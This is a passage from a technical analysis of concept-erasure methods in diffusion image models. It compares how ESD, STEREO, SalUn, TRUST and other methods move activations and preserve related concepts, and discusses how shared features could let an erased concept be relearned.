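The theorem concerns how activations move, so Wang and colleagues also measured this movement directly. In the middle block, six methods for erasing horses moved the activations for horse prompts by roughly 6 to 16 units. TRUST moved them by 15.8 units on average, compared with 8.8 for ponies, donkeys and deer and 3.1 for castles and cars. All six methods moved the activations for the related animals further than those for the unrelated objects, though SalUn did so only slightly. STEREO moved the activations for the related animals further than those for horses.

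A second measurement used a layer in the up blocks and kept all image positions instead of averaging them, which makes the numbers larger. It gives the average distance moved by each target's neighbours:

| Method | Castle | Cat | Horse | Bear | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 128 | 195 | 214 | 221 | 235 |
| STEREO | 76 | 234 | 233 | 241 | 257 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72 | 111 | 151 | 123 | 124 |
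| EDiff | 68 | 163 | 178 | 172 | 176 |
| SalUn | 88 | 221 | 216 | 220 | 215 |

Every method moved the animals' neighbours further than the castle's, which fits the higher minimums for animals. Among the four animals, whose κ values are close together, the order is much less regular.

Distance is a poor measure of damage, though. ESD moved the castle's neighbours further than STEREO did (128 against 76), yet it preserved 83% of them, while STEREO preserved only 32%. The direction of the movement evidently matters as well as the distance, so even a correct lower bound on distance would not guarantee that donkeys look worse.

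The value of L is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in the original model and found that the chance of drawing a concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of movement. At that value, the minimum movement for horses is about 4.4 units, and TRUST's is 8.8. But the proof compares the same prompt in two models, and an edit could change the image through skip connections or later layers that this activation doesn't capture.

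They derive a much smaller L, about 0.0034, from STEREO's movements in the second measurement, and it is nearly the same for all five targets. The derivation assumes that the bound holds exactly, so this number can't confirm the bound. It also comes from a different layer and from unaveraged activations, so it isn't in the same units as 0.174.

### Other layers and models

The ranking of targets by κ is fairly stable, but the values vary by step and layer. For castles, κ is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40. At step 25, it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers, and in the up-block layer used for the table above, it is higher for castles than for cats.

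Fifty samples also give little information about a volume. In 1,280 dimensions, two balls of equal size share only about 7% of their volume when their centres are a tenth of a radius apart, but the estimate would count each centre as fully covered by the other ball. The published values are therefore better understood as the share of horse prompts that resemble a neighbour's prompts at one layer.

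On SDXL, a larger model that also uses cross-attention, ESD preserved 91% of neighbours when erasing cats, 85% for castles and 77% for dogs. Preservation fell as κ rose (0.65, 0.72 and 0.92), as predicted, but this result covers only one method and three targets. On FLUX, the closest available estimate of κ was near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot, so that estimate can't be used to test the theory. ESD still preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbours on FLUX, compared with at least 95% of unrelated concepts.

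### Are shared parts a trace of the target?

Suppose a model draws a horse using ten features, and a donkey needs nine of them. An edit that erases horses without affecting donkeys has to leave those nine features working, so most of the features for drawing a horse remain in the network. κ doesn't measure this overlap. It is zero if the tenth feature always keeps the two animals further apart than the radius allows, even though they share the other nine.

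How much two concepts appear to share also depends on how a researcher divides up the activations. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron's features also degraded flowers in cartoon style. They trained a new SAE with an extra loss that pulls together activations with the same concept label and pushes apart those with different labels. This reduced the overlap and interference between concepts, although the diffusion model had not changed. At the level of neurons, the TRUST paper, *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), found that "cat" and "cat on a table" had only seven concept neurons in common, with 17 and 20 of their own. Both prompts describe a cat, so having few neurons in common doesn't rule out shared content.

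A model trained without horses is again the right comparison, although *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes such retraining as impractical. That model would presumably still learn hooves and manes from donkeys and zebras, so the nine shared features don't count as traces of horses. The trace would be the tenth feature, or a surviving ability to combine all ten in a horse's proportions. The combination matters because a model can generate features of an animal without generating the animal, as when Shi and colleagues restored cat fur without a cat.

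Finding shared features in an erased model also doesn't show whether the method redirected the concept or destroyed it. Redirection leaves these features alone, and a careful attempt at destruction has to spare them so that the model can still generate related concepts such as donkeys. Comparing cat prompts with dog prompts partly avoids this problem, because subtracting one average activation from the other cancels the features the two animals share. Comparing cat prompts with prompts for empty streets would pick up features that any animal activates.

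Whatever their origin, the shared features matter to a developer who wants to keep an erased concept from returning. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* that retained concepts such as "skin" help a model relearn nudity during fine-tuning. They add a training objective that shrinks the gradient for relearning the erased concept and turns it against the gradient for related concepts. Relearning nudity should then be slower and damage the model's ability to draw skin.
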